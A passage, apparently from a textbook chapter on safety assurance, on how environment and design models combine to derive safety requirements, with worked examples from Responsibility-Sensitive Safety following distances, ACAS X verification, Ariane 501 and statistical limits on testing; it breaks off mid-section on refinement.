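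A committee can decide which of these figures a careful developer should use, and a court may later rely on its decision. But E describes the world, so agreeing on a figure does not make E true. If a child runs into the road faster than the bound, E is wrong, even if everyone agreed the bound was reasonable. The phrase "credible or measurable rate" also sets no threshold, so two developers could follow the standard and accept very different rates of violation.

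The agreement also covers only part of E. IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the group that wrote the standard, places perception and prediction errors outside the standard's scope and says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The slides called it the only standard to provide "a framework for acceptable risk". That is the group's own assessment, and it is hard to reconcile with a standard that leaves out both the values and the sensors.

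The environment model still needs values for its bounds. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, took them from drone recordings of traffic on a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings lasted almost three hours and included 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A program found every case of a given situation and kept the largest value of each quantity as the bound. For a car ahead, the hardest braking in 328 cases was 2.01 m/s².

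That figure is far too low for a safety argument, because the recordings contain few emergencies and their largest value describes ordinary driving on a campus. A car braking at 2.01 m/s² from 50 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop, but at 10 m/s² it needs less than 10. A following car designed on the assumption that the car ahead brakes no harder than 2.01 m/s² would leave far too small a gap. The formula that turns such bounds into a following distance is part of the derivation of R from the two models.

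New cases can also exceed a bound set at the observed maximum. If cases are alike and independent, each is equally likely to be the most extreme, so the next case exceeds the maximum of the first n with probability 1/(n + 1), or about 0.3% for 328 cases. If a car met ten such situations a day, the bound would be broken about once a month. A maximum can also be too high, because a single bad reading can set it. The maximum speed that Certad and colleagues give for crossing pedestrians is 8.24 metres per second (30 km/h), which could come from a sprinter or a tracking error.

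### Comparing the model with the world

No model matches the world in every respect, so testing an environment model starts with stating what the model will be used for. A driving simulator with accurate tyres and crude graphics may be good enough for working out stopping distances, but not for testing a camera that detects pedestrians in the rain. Engineers call a model's closeness to the real thing its fidelity, and a model needs fidelity only in the respects that its use depends on.

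To check the environment model, engineers compare simulation with field data. They might brake a car from 50 km/h on a wet test track 50 times, recording the depth of water and the state of the tyres, and then repeat each run in the simulator from the same starting conditions. Suppose the real car stops in 16 to 25 metres and the simulated one in 18 to 22, with an average of 20 metres in both (illustrative figures). The simulator predicts the average stop well, but it fails for a safety argument because the real car needed up to 25 metres and the simulated car never needed more than 22. The engineers need new runs for this comparison, because a model will agree with the runs they used to adjust it.

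Dangerous cases are rare in ordinary driving, so engineers also search for them. In simulation, a program can vary the speeds, distances and braking of the other cars within the bounds in E, and further explore the variations that come closest to a collision. IEEE describes using its assumptions this way, with the bounds defining a space of possible test cases and physics ruling out some of the combinations. The search may reveal that a design can collide even when the world stays within E, but it cannot reveal an error in E, because the simulated traffic obeys E by construction.

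People can find errors in E only by observing the world. They can search field recordings for any car that braked harder than the bound, or take measurements on icy hills and outside schools at closing time. One confirmed violation refutes the bound. Finding no violation is encouraging but does not give a failure rate, because the searchers chose the cases rather than sampling them at random from real use.

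### How much a clean record can prove

Random trials do support a failure rate. Suppose the world violates E with probability p in each of n independent trials, such as hours of driving. The probability of seeing no violation in any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

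For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, after n trials with no violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no violations would be less than 5%. For example, 300 hours without a violation support a claim of at most one violation in 100 hours.

For a target of one in a billion per hour, n must be about 3 billion hours. One car would have to drive day and night for about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 cars for 34 years. A single violation would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and the engineers would need over 50% more driving.

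Butler and Finelli reached similar figures for software. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. With 10,000 copies on test, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days.

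Engineers cannot use simulation to speed up tests of the environment model, E. A simulator may run a thousand times faster than real traffic, but it replaces the world with E, so the extra hours test the system rather than E. Hours of real driving are also less independent than the formula requires. For example, ten thousand cars on the same dry roads in the same summer provide almost no evidence about snow.

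Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by treating probability as degree of belief. If an observer starts with no information about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance of seeing a billion more.

An observer with prior knowledge starts with more confidence, but testing adds little to it. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the probability that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours of testing without failure is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ, where a and b represent the prior belief. With a = 1 and b = 1 million hours, the observer gives the program an even chance of lasting a million hours before any testing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer gives it an even chance of lasting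 another 1,001,000 hours. Nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior belief, which Littlewood and Strigini insist must have a scientific foundation.

### What other evidence can carry

Physical knowledge can provide that foundation for some parts of E. A tyre on a dry road can push back against a car with a force roughly equal to the car's weight, so friction limits braking to about the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². Germany's figure of 10 m/s² is therefore based on physics as well as agreement, and tests of tyres and road surfaces are enough to support it without 3 billion hours of traffic.

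But a physical argument covers only the mechanism it describes. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry at 50 km/h, it may stop within a metre, even without braking. That is a deceleration of almost 100 m/s², ten times the bound. The engineer has to use data to estimate how often this happens.

Accident records can help because the traffic that the automated car will join already exists. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put road deaths in the United States at about 40,000 a year and the fatal accident rate at a little over 10 per billion miles. These figures imply more than 3 trillion miles of driving a year, or about 100 billion hours at their assumed average of 30 miles an hour. Each year of driving is therefore over 30 times the 3 billion hours that the rule of three requires. But the records are much less detailed than test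 data. They mostly cover crashes, seldom show how hard anyone braked, and come from roads where nearly everyone was dealing with human drivers.

Success with earlier models is much weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no information and sees a method succeed n times out of n should put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten environment models that held up in service, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing, even if all the projects were equally alike. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of how alike two software projects are.

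Bloomfield and Rushby explain how aircraft makers justify a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours without testing for a billion hours. Careful analysis of the design gives them, say, 95% confidence that the system contains no faults. Testing for n hours without failure then supports a prediction of about 10n more hours without failure. The makers also do not need assurance for the whole lifetime on the first day. If the first aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to start, and each year of safe service then supports the next. People who fly in the early years face a higher estimated risk than those who fly later, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the risk is tolerable throughout.

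This method works for an environment model only if there is an equally strong reason for the initial confidence. It also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is reasonable for gravity but doubtful for pedestrians, whose behavior may change as they get used to automated cars.

### Open systems and what nobody can verify

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that it is impossible to verify or validate models of the natural world. They use "verify" to mean "show to be true", which is more than engineers usually mean by it.

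Their argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. An arithmetic problem is closed because it contains everything that affects the answer. An aquifer is open because the movement of water through it depends on the properties of rock that nobody has drilled, and on processes that the modellers may have left out. A correct prediction does not prove that the model is true, since two errors may have cancelled out, and a quite different model might have predicted the same thing. Observations can support a model to some degree, but models that give the same results for everything measured so far may make different predictions about the future.

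The argument rules out any claim that tests have proved E true. But a safety argument requires only that E allow every flow of the water that can occur, and a wide bound can do that even when the details are unknown. Rival models are also less of a problem, because an engineer can let E include everything that any of them allows instead of choosing between them, as a scientist looking for the true model must. The engineer can also narrow the claim to an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is designed to operate, such as dry roads at up to 50 km/h. E then has to hold only under those conditions.

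These replies do not deal with an influence that nobody has thought of, because engineers can widen a bound only on a quantity already in the model. If a braking model leaves out oil on the road, allowing for ten times the rainfall will not necessarily cover it. The curtain over the heater's sensor and the aquaplaning tyres in the textbook version of the Warsaw accident are omissions of this kind. Hazard analysis makes such omissions less likely, and checks during operation may catch some before they do harm, but no number of successful predictions shows that none are left.

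### Ariane 501

An environment model can also fail because engineers reuse it in a setting where it is no longer true. On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, Ariane 501. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and motion. The system's software came from the older Ariane 4.

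One routine converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value exceeded this limit. The software had no protection against the resulting error, so the unit shut down. The backup unit was running the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart under the air pressure.

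The engineers deliberately omitted the protection. They had found seven values that might cause such an error, but protected only four to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory, on which horizontal velocity built up about five times as fast. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

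D and the Ariane 4 environment model, E, together entailed that the value would fit. The new rocket used the same software, but its trajectory lay outside E. Every successful Ariane 4 flight was evidence only about Ariane 4's trajectory, so for the rule of three, the number of trials in the new environment was zero.

A single test of the real unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the error, without billions of hours of testing. The board found that the specification for the unit did not include Ariane 5's trajectory data, and that nobody had tested the unit on that trajectory. In simulations of the whole rocket, the engineers had replaced the unit with software that imitated its output. Sun and Fleming recommend writing the assumption next to the bound. A note such as "the value stays below 32,767 on Ariane 4 trajectories" might have prompted someone to test the unit on Ariane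 5's trajectory.

### Simulators and world models today

Reuse is also the main worry in recent work on world models, which in AI are models that predict how an environment will change in response to actions. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) warns that an error in one environment can spread to every system trained in it and every certificate based on it. It requires whoever deploys a system to establish that the environment is valid for the intended use before anyone relies on it. This duty depends on the use, not the type of model. A simulator would need validation if its results supported a decision about brakes, but not if it produced scenes for a film.

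The framework requires real-world tests before anyone deploys a system trained in simulation, and measurements of how well its performance carries over to real conditions. It also requires safe behaviour when the system meets something missing from the simulated environment, and a record of the simulator version used. Finally, it requires defending the model against attackers, who might poison the data behind it or tamper with the sensors that update it. The rule of three does not account for such attacks because it assumes that violations occur at random. An attacker chooses when to act, so years without an attack are weak evidence about the next one.

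These principles don't include thresholds, and the science needed to evaluate world models is incomplete, according to the framework. Road-vehicle engineers have somewhat more specific guidance. IEEE followed its standard with a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops and validate them. IEEE amended the standard itself in 2025. Following the recommended practice does not guarantee a safe system either, according to its scope statement.

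Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that most current world models are built for a different job. They predict what is likely to happen next, and they usually do not state their assumptions, their limits or the bounds on their uncertainty. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, for example. The engineer needs to know how much less safe a particular car becomes when visibility drops, which is a question about cause and not correlation. Zou offers no experiment to show how serious the gap is, but the point agrees with the difference between a prediction and a set. (Environment models that come from machine learning raise further problems, which belong with learned components in general.)

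Zou also notes that a project's planner, simulator, monitors and safety case may each have their own model of the same world. These models can disagree without anyone noticing. If the proof allows for the car ahead braking at up to 10 m/s², but the simulator never brakes it harder than 6 m/s², then even a million simulated hours without a failure include no test of braking between 6 and 10 m/s².

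## Deriving safety from the two models

How far an automated car should stay behind the car ahead depends on the agreed bound on how hard the car ahead may brake, but also on how soon the automated car reacts and how hard it can brake. The last two belong in the design model, D. If D requires only that the car "keeps a safe distance", it allows a car that takes a minute to react. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), that car would travel 1.8 km before it began to brake.

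### What the design model has to fix

In a derivation, anything that D leaves open counts as something the system may do. Before engineers can derive R, they have to fix at least the following in D:

- States. D lists the conditions the system can be in and what moves it from one to another. The heater's state has to include a clock as well as "on" or "off", because D gives it 30 seconds to cut its power.
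- Timing. The controller in Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars, holds each steering and acceleration command for up to 0.03 seconds by default. A car at 30 m/s travels 0.9 metres in that time, and the proof has to cover that motion too.
- Interfaces. D states which quantities the system reads and sets, and how large the errors in them may be.
- Behaviour on failure. If the radar goes silent, D has to say whether the car brakes or carries on. If D is silent as well, the derivation has to allow for a car that accelerates.

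D can leave the rest unspecified, and a less specific D is often easier to reason about. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes a first model that followed Autoware's controller fairly closely, but its trigonometric functions made the proof difficult. Ishii then proved safety for a more abstract model, in which the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration within stated limits, and separately measured to what extent the real software conformed to that model.

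D can also specify very little about most of the software. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) describe a car with two controllers in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*. A nominal controller does the everyday driving, and a safety controller checks each acceleration it requests and replaces any that would be dangerous. The nominal controller may request any acceleration within certain bounds, so the proof only has to examine the safety controller's decisions.

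### Methods of proof

The choice of method depends on the kind of model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that differential equations are enough for a simple control system. Models of more complex systems add state machines, and models of systems that combine computing with physical motion use timed or hybrid automata, which can switch between states and change continuously.

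An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true whatever happens. To prove R with one, an engineer shows that the initial state satisfies the invariant, that one more round of control and motion cannot make it false, and that it implies R. R itself seldom works as the invariant. For example, a bedroom at 27.9 °C with the heater on satisfies R now but may not a minute later. The engineer needs a stronger statement, such as "if the heater is on and the sensor reached 25 °C s seconds ago, then s is at most 30 and the warmest air is at most 26 + s/60 °C". Finding an invariant takes some insight, but the proof then covers any number of heating cycles over any length of time.

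A model checker is a program that explores every state a finite model can reach. If one of these states violates R, the program prints the steps that lead to it, and engineers can usually see what went wrong. If none does, R holds throughout the model. The main obstacle is the number of states, since ten components with ten states each have 10 billion combinations. Engineers also have to round temperatures and speeds to a finite list of values, so the result applies to the rounded model.

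Reachability analysis starts from the set of all initial states the models allow and calculates sets that contain every state the system could reach within a given time. The original heater derivation was a small example, since it bounded the warmest air at each stage. The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones. If they stay below 28 °C, the room is safe for that period. If they cross it, either the room is unsafe or the calculation was too coarse, and the engineer can't yet tell which.

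Cars and aircraft mix decisions with continuous motion, and a journey has no fixed length, so engineers often combine an invariant with a hybrid-system proof. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023), the safety claims have this form:

init → [(ctrl; motion)*] safe

The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if init holds at the start, every run ends safely, however many times the controller acts and the cars move. With angle brackets instead, it would mean only that some run ends safely. The notation belongs to differential dynamic logic, and a program called KeYmaera X checks each step of the proof.

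### Assumptions that prove too much

If D and E contradict each other, they entail any requirement at all, even that the baby's room always exceeds 28 °C.

Checking that both models allow at least one common history is necessary, but it can miss a contradiction that rules out only the histories that matter. Suppose one engineer writes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², and another writes that whenever it brakes from 30 m/s it stops within 40 metres. Stopping from that speed in 40 metres takes at least 11.25 m/s², so in this model no car can brake from 30 m/s. The check still succeeds because the model allows steady driving. But the model contains no emergency stops from 30 m/s, so an engineer could "prove" that a gap of one metre is enough for them.

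Selvaraj and colleagues examine two errors that let a faulty controller pass verification. One is to make the assumptions so strict that the controller never has to do anything. For instance, if the assumptions allow the car only to brake, the proof succeeds whatever the controller decides.

The other error is to model an environment that adapts to the controller. The model must limit where obstacles can appear, because no controller can avoid one that appears directly in front of a moving car. One possible assumption is that obstacles are always far enough away for the car to stop, but that distance depends on the car's speed, which the controller influences. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 112.5 metres from 30 m/s. If the model applies this assumption in every round, a controller that accelerates towards an obstacle makes the obstacle move away, and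 the two never meet.

Selvaraj and colleagues prove that certain conditions on the invariant and the assumptions rule out both errors. A cruder test is to replace the controller with one that never brakes and retry the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the original did not depend on the controller.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known derivation for automated cars is in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, researchers at the driving technology company Mobileye. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. No car can guarantee to avoid every collision. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident. It turns the legal duty of reasonable care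 into five exactly defined rules, the first of which is not to hit another car from behind. This rule, called R below, is much weaker than "no collisions".

Two cars are driving in the same direction along a single lane. The derivation uses six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s | Measured state |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s | Measured state |
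| ρ | Longest time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s | Prescribed |
| a | Hardest acceleration by the rear car in that time | 3 m/s² | Prescribed |
| b_min | Weakest braking by the rear car after that | 4 m/s² | Prescribed |
| b_max | Hardest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² | Described |

The values are illustrative. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car first travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², or 15.4 metres, and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ, or 31.5 m/s. A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v stops in v²/(2b), so the rear car needs another 124.0 metres. The front car needs only 56.25 metres. The rear car must not pass the place where the front car stops, so the gap at the start has to be at least:

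d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

This comes to about 83.2 metres, compared with 60 metres under the two-second rule. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.

The calculation compares only the cars' final positions, so ruling out an earlier collision requires a further argument. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that b_min is smaller than b_max, so after the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

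To cover a whole journey rather than a single emergency stop, RSS also prescribes a "proper response". When the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the result to journeys of any length by induction. The rear car starts from a safe gap, and the gap must become unsafe before it can hit anything. From that moment, the proper response avoids a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument then applies to the rest of the journey.

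Strauss and Mitsch proved the same rule in KeYmaera X. Their invariant is, in essence, that the rear car's stopping point never lies beyond the front car's:

x_r + v_r²/(2·b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here x_r and x_f are the cars' positions. When both cars travel at 30 m/s, the invariant requires a gap of 56.25 metres, so a gap of 83.2 metres leaves about 27 metres to spare. In the worst case, over the next half second, the rear car speeds up to 31.5 m/s and the front car slows to 26 m/s. The gap shrinks only slightly, to 81.8 metres, but the invariant now requires 81.8 metres, so the rear car has to brake. The proof covers every controller that obeys these limits, whatever it does when the gap is safe.

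### Two collisions under a valid proof

If the rear car keeps its 83.2-metre gap but can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs a braking distance of 165 metres and has only 124. It hits the front car, which has already stopped, at about 15.7 m/s, or 57 km/h. To satisfy R with these brakes, it would have needed a gap of 124.5 metres.

If instead the rear car performs as prescribed but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the front car stops in 45 metres rather than 56.25, and the rear car hits it at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). The derivation is still valid in both cases, because each collision happens when one of its premises is false.

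In the collision at 9.5 m/s, E is wrong. The collision at 15.7 m/s is harder to attribute to one model than the table suggests. If the brake pads are worn, the car no longer conforms to D. But the road's grip on the tyres also limits braking. If a well-maintained car is on ice, the false premise is an assumption about the road that D relies on but doesn't state. An engineer who writes "brakes at 4 m/s² or more" in D should therefore state in E that the road has enough grip for that braking.

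The engineer also cannot avoid the problem by assuming the worst. If b_max is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap grows to 139.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

### Slopes, grip and measurement error

Mobileye's parent company, Intel, supported an outside review of RSS. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, confirmed the formula for ordinary cases but found that it misses some collisions that happen during braking, because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. These collisions occur when the rear car is the faster one after the response time and also has the better brakes. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s, and the front one is a lorry that brakes at no more than 4 m/s²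 while the rear car brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a negative number, so d is zero. Yet the rear car closes by 0.9 metres while it is reacting and by another 1.5 metres while it brakes to the lorry's speed, so it needs a gap of at least 2.4 metres.

The 2017 proof does not cover this case because it assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. Koopman and colleagues give a second formula for it. An engineer who copied only the first formula, without its assumptions, would have no warning that the proof does not apply here.

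The other difficulties concern the values that go into the formula. Koopman and colleagues derive several from ordinary mechanics:

- On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. A gradient of 5% takes about 0.5 m/s² from both cars, and d rises from 83 to about 97 metres.
- In a bend, tyres need some of their grip to turn the car. If they can supply 8 m/s² in total and the bend takes 6, only about 5.3 remain for braking.
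- Grip varies over short distances. The front car's tyres may be on a cleared track through snow while the rear car's are on ice beside it.
- Some tyres grip with a force greater than the car's weight, so a proof cannot treat the acceleration of gravity as a firm upper limit on b_max without a rule about which tyres people may fit.

Measurement also adds errors. If the rear car is travelling at 31 m/s when its sensor reads 30, it needs 8.5 metres more than it calculated. Taking more readings reduces random error, but Koopman and colleagues point out that a run of bad readings is always possible, and that a car has little time to collect more before it must act.

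Some events violate the assumptions. A boulder can fall onto the road and stop the front car almost at once, or another car can cut into the gap. Koopman and colleagues also describe an icy valley where the front car slides down one side, up the other and then backwards into the car behind. The same-direction proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that cars never move backwards.

A single set of bounds covering all conditions would require a gap between cars that is too long to be practical on most days. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a required gap of 40.5 metres when the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is the acceleration of gravity) and the front car at no more than 1 g. The gap grows to 695.3 metres when the rear car is on ice and may manage only 0.05 g. They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, or μODDs, such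 as "flat dry road" and "icy hill", each with its own strict bounds and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified the region it is in.

More recent work keeps the formula and adjusts its inputs. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses RSS distances to classify driving situations as safe or dangerous. *VLM-CASE* (2026) ties the rear car's braking to the reported road surface, and adds a margin that grows with speed and falls to zero in perfect visibility. In the example above, a surface that allows braking at only 2.9 m/s² would raise the gap from 83 to about 130 metres before the margin is added. E must then include the assumption that the surface report is right, instead of the assumption that grip is good everywhere.

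### ACAS X and its pilot

Proving something about an existing industrial system is harder than proving it about RSS, a rule that its designers made easy to prove. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) examined ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the FAA was developing for all large aircraft. The system monitors other aircraft and gives the pilot vertical instructions such as "Do Not Climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more". R is that no other aircraft, called an intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

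ACAS X relies on a large table that scores every possible instruction in every situation. Its designers computed the scores by optimisation, with a heavy penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The table therefore trades some safety for fewer alerts. It divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many for a direct hybrid-system proof.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore began without the table. For each instruction, they worked out the set of encounters in which following it prevents a near-collision, and proved in KeYmaera X that this set is safe. They then checked whether the table gives each instruction inside its safe set. The proofs use symbols instead of fixed numbers, so engineers can reuse them when the table changes.

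The environment model makes these assumptions:

- The pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds of a first instruction, or 3 seconds of a stronger one that follows it.
- The pilot then accelerates up or down at g/4 or more (g/3 for the stronger instruction) until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed.
- Until the pilot complies, the aircraft's vertical acceleration stays within a limit, usually g/2.
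- The intruder climbs or descends at a constant rate.
- Seen from above, the two aircraft move relative to each other in a straight line at constant speed.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second. One pilot is instructed to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Accelerating at g/4, the aircraft reaches that rate in 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It needs another 2.4 seconds to gain 100 feet in total. The other aircraft must still be more than 500 feet away at that point, so the instruction is safe only if it comes when the two are at least 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before responding, they must be at least 8,900 feet apart. The proof requires an even greater distance because the aircraft might descend during the delay.

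The pilot in the model may also climb faster than the instruction requires, so the proof covers infinitely many flight paths. It does not cover a pilot who responds in any other way. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after air traffic control and TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, gave conflicting advice. The 5-second assumption needs the same kind of evidence as the 3-second response assumed in the safety assessment of the 737 MAX.

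### The real table against the safe sets

Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe sets with version 13 of the table, at all 648 billion combinations of values that it stores. The comparison took about eight days on ten 48-core computers. They counted a counterexample wherever the table's instruction did not satisfy the proved condition but another instruction would have.

Jeannin and colleagues first checked whether each instruction was safe if the pilot followed it forever. They covered the roughly 196 billion combinations in which no earlier instruction was in force and found about 15 billion counterexamples, though the total varied slightly with the pilot's delay and acceleration. Many were harmless, because ACAS X often begins with a mild instruction and strengthens it later. They therefore proved a second set of conditions, under which an instruction is acceptable if a later one can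 still prevent the near-collision. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained.

In one counterexample to the stricter condition, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, and the aircraft are closing at 200 feet per second. The intruder is descending at 25 feet per second and the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 33. If nobody intervenes, they reach the same height after about 10 seconds, while still about 1,900 feet apart, and are more than 400 feet apart vertically when they come close. But the table gives the instruction "Do Not Climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off 68 feet above its starting height. The intruder is then only 95 feet higher when it comes within 500 feet horizontally after 17.5 seconds, so obeying the instruction causes a near-collision unless ACAS X changes it in time.

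The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulation and was already correcting it. This is reassuring about the simulations, but they test a finite number of encounters, while a proof covers every encounter its assumptions allow.

The remaining counterexamples include cases that no later instruction can repair. In one, both aircraft are descending. The intruder is 300 feet above and descending faster, and the table tells the pilot to keep descending. The strongest descent available is only 500 feet a minute faster than the current one, which is not enough to avoid the intruder. An instruction not to descend would have been safe.

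The count of 15 billion out of 196 billion does not mean that 8% of instructions are dangerous, because the table's entries are not a sample of real flights. The proved conditions are also sufficient for safety but not always necessary, so an instruction can fail them and still be safe. The comparison could also miss unsafe instructions, because it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds and checked only stored values. In flight, ACAS X works from imperfect sensors and interpolates between entries. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

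The model does not cover an intruder that turns or changes its rate of climb. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, say that such restrictions limit the usefulness of the earlier guarantees in real airspace. They instead treat the encounter as a game in which both aircraft manoeuvre independently.

### From a proof to a probability of harm

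Koopman and colleagues keep probability out of the proof. They object to calling a value the worst case when it is only very likely to be the worst, because this hides the chance that it is wrong. But somebody still has to estimate that chance and combine it with the other chances of error.

If harm occurs, in the sense that R is false, then the built system has departed from D, or the world has left E, or harm has occurred while both models held. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so:

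P(harm) ≤ P(relevant non-conformance) + P(world leaves E) + P(harm that the proof allows)

"Relevant" excludes faults that don't affect the derivation, such as a broken reading lamp. The last term is zero if D and E entail R, and positive if the proof gives only a probability, for example because under E the radar misses the car ahead on rare occasions. The causes need not be independent. If icy weather both damages brakes and makes other drivers skid, the sum counts some events twice, which can only make it too high.

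Suppose that, for each hour of driving, engineers estimate a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ that the brakes fall short of D, 5 × 10⁻⁷ that the front car or the road falls outside E, and 1 × 10⁻⁸ that the radar misses the car ahead in a way the proof allows. The total is 5.3 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in 1.9 million hours. Making the brakes ten times more reliable would lower the total only to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, because nearly all of the risk comes from the front car or the road falling outside E.

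Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have fatal accidents at a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour, and they want automated cars to reach 10⁻⁹. In the example, the rate would be 530 times that target if every violation killed someone. Most would not, since the gap is often longer than d and many collisions are survivable, but the engineers need evidence for whatever fraction of violations they claim are fatal.

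These are all rates per hour. Doubt about a premise is a different kind of quantity. Suppose the engineers are 95% sure that their estimates are right, but see a 5% chance that they have overlooked something common, such as a type of lorry with unusually strong brakes. The 5% is not a probability per hour, so they cannot add it to 5.3 × 10⁻⁷. They have to ask what the rate would be if the doubt were justified. If the answer is 10⁻⁴ per hour, the average over the two possibilities is:

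0.95 × 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is ten times the original estimate, and nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the engineers are wrong about E. The figure averages two very different outcomes for a fleet, because an error in E affects every car that relies on it. With 10,000 cars on the road, there would be a violation about every 190 hours if the engineers are right and about every hour if they are wrong.

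Driving data can quickly reduce this kind of doubt. If violations occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, 100,000 hours of representative driving should produce about ten, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 20,000. A record with no violations would therefore all but rule out the strong-braking lorry. By the rule of three, supporting the rate of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would take almost 6 million hours without a violation.

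## Checking that the built system matches its design model

In the driving example, engineers estimated a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour that the brakes fall short of D. To support that estimate, they have to check every stage between the design model and the car on the road. Programmers write source code, a compiler translates it into machine instructions, and a processor runs them. A factory then builds thousands of cars, and their parts wear out over time.

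Each stage can introduce different errors. The bedroom heater's software must switch the output off within 5 seconds of the input register reaching 24.5 °C. A programmer may write "more than 24.5" instead of "24.5 or more", or a compiler may mistranslate a correct program. The processor may have a flaw, and the factory may fit the wrong relay or load an outdated version of the software. A colleague reading the source code could spot the programmer's mistake but none of the other errors.

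### Refinement and what it leaves behind

Each stage should refine the one before it. A concrete description refines an abstract one if everything the concrete one can do is something the abstract one allows. If S is the set of histories that the source code allows and M is the set that the machine code allows, the chain is:

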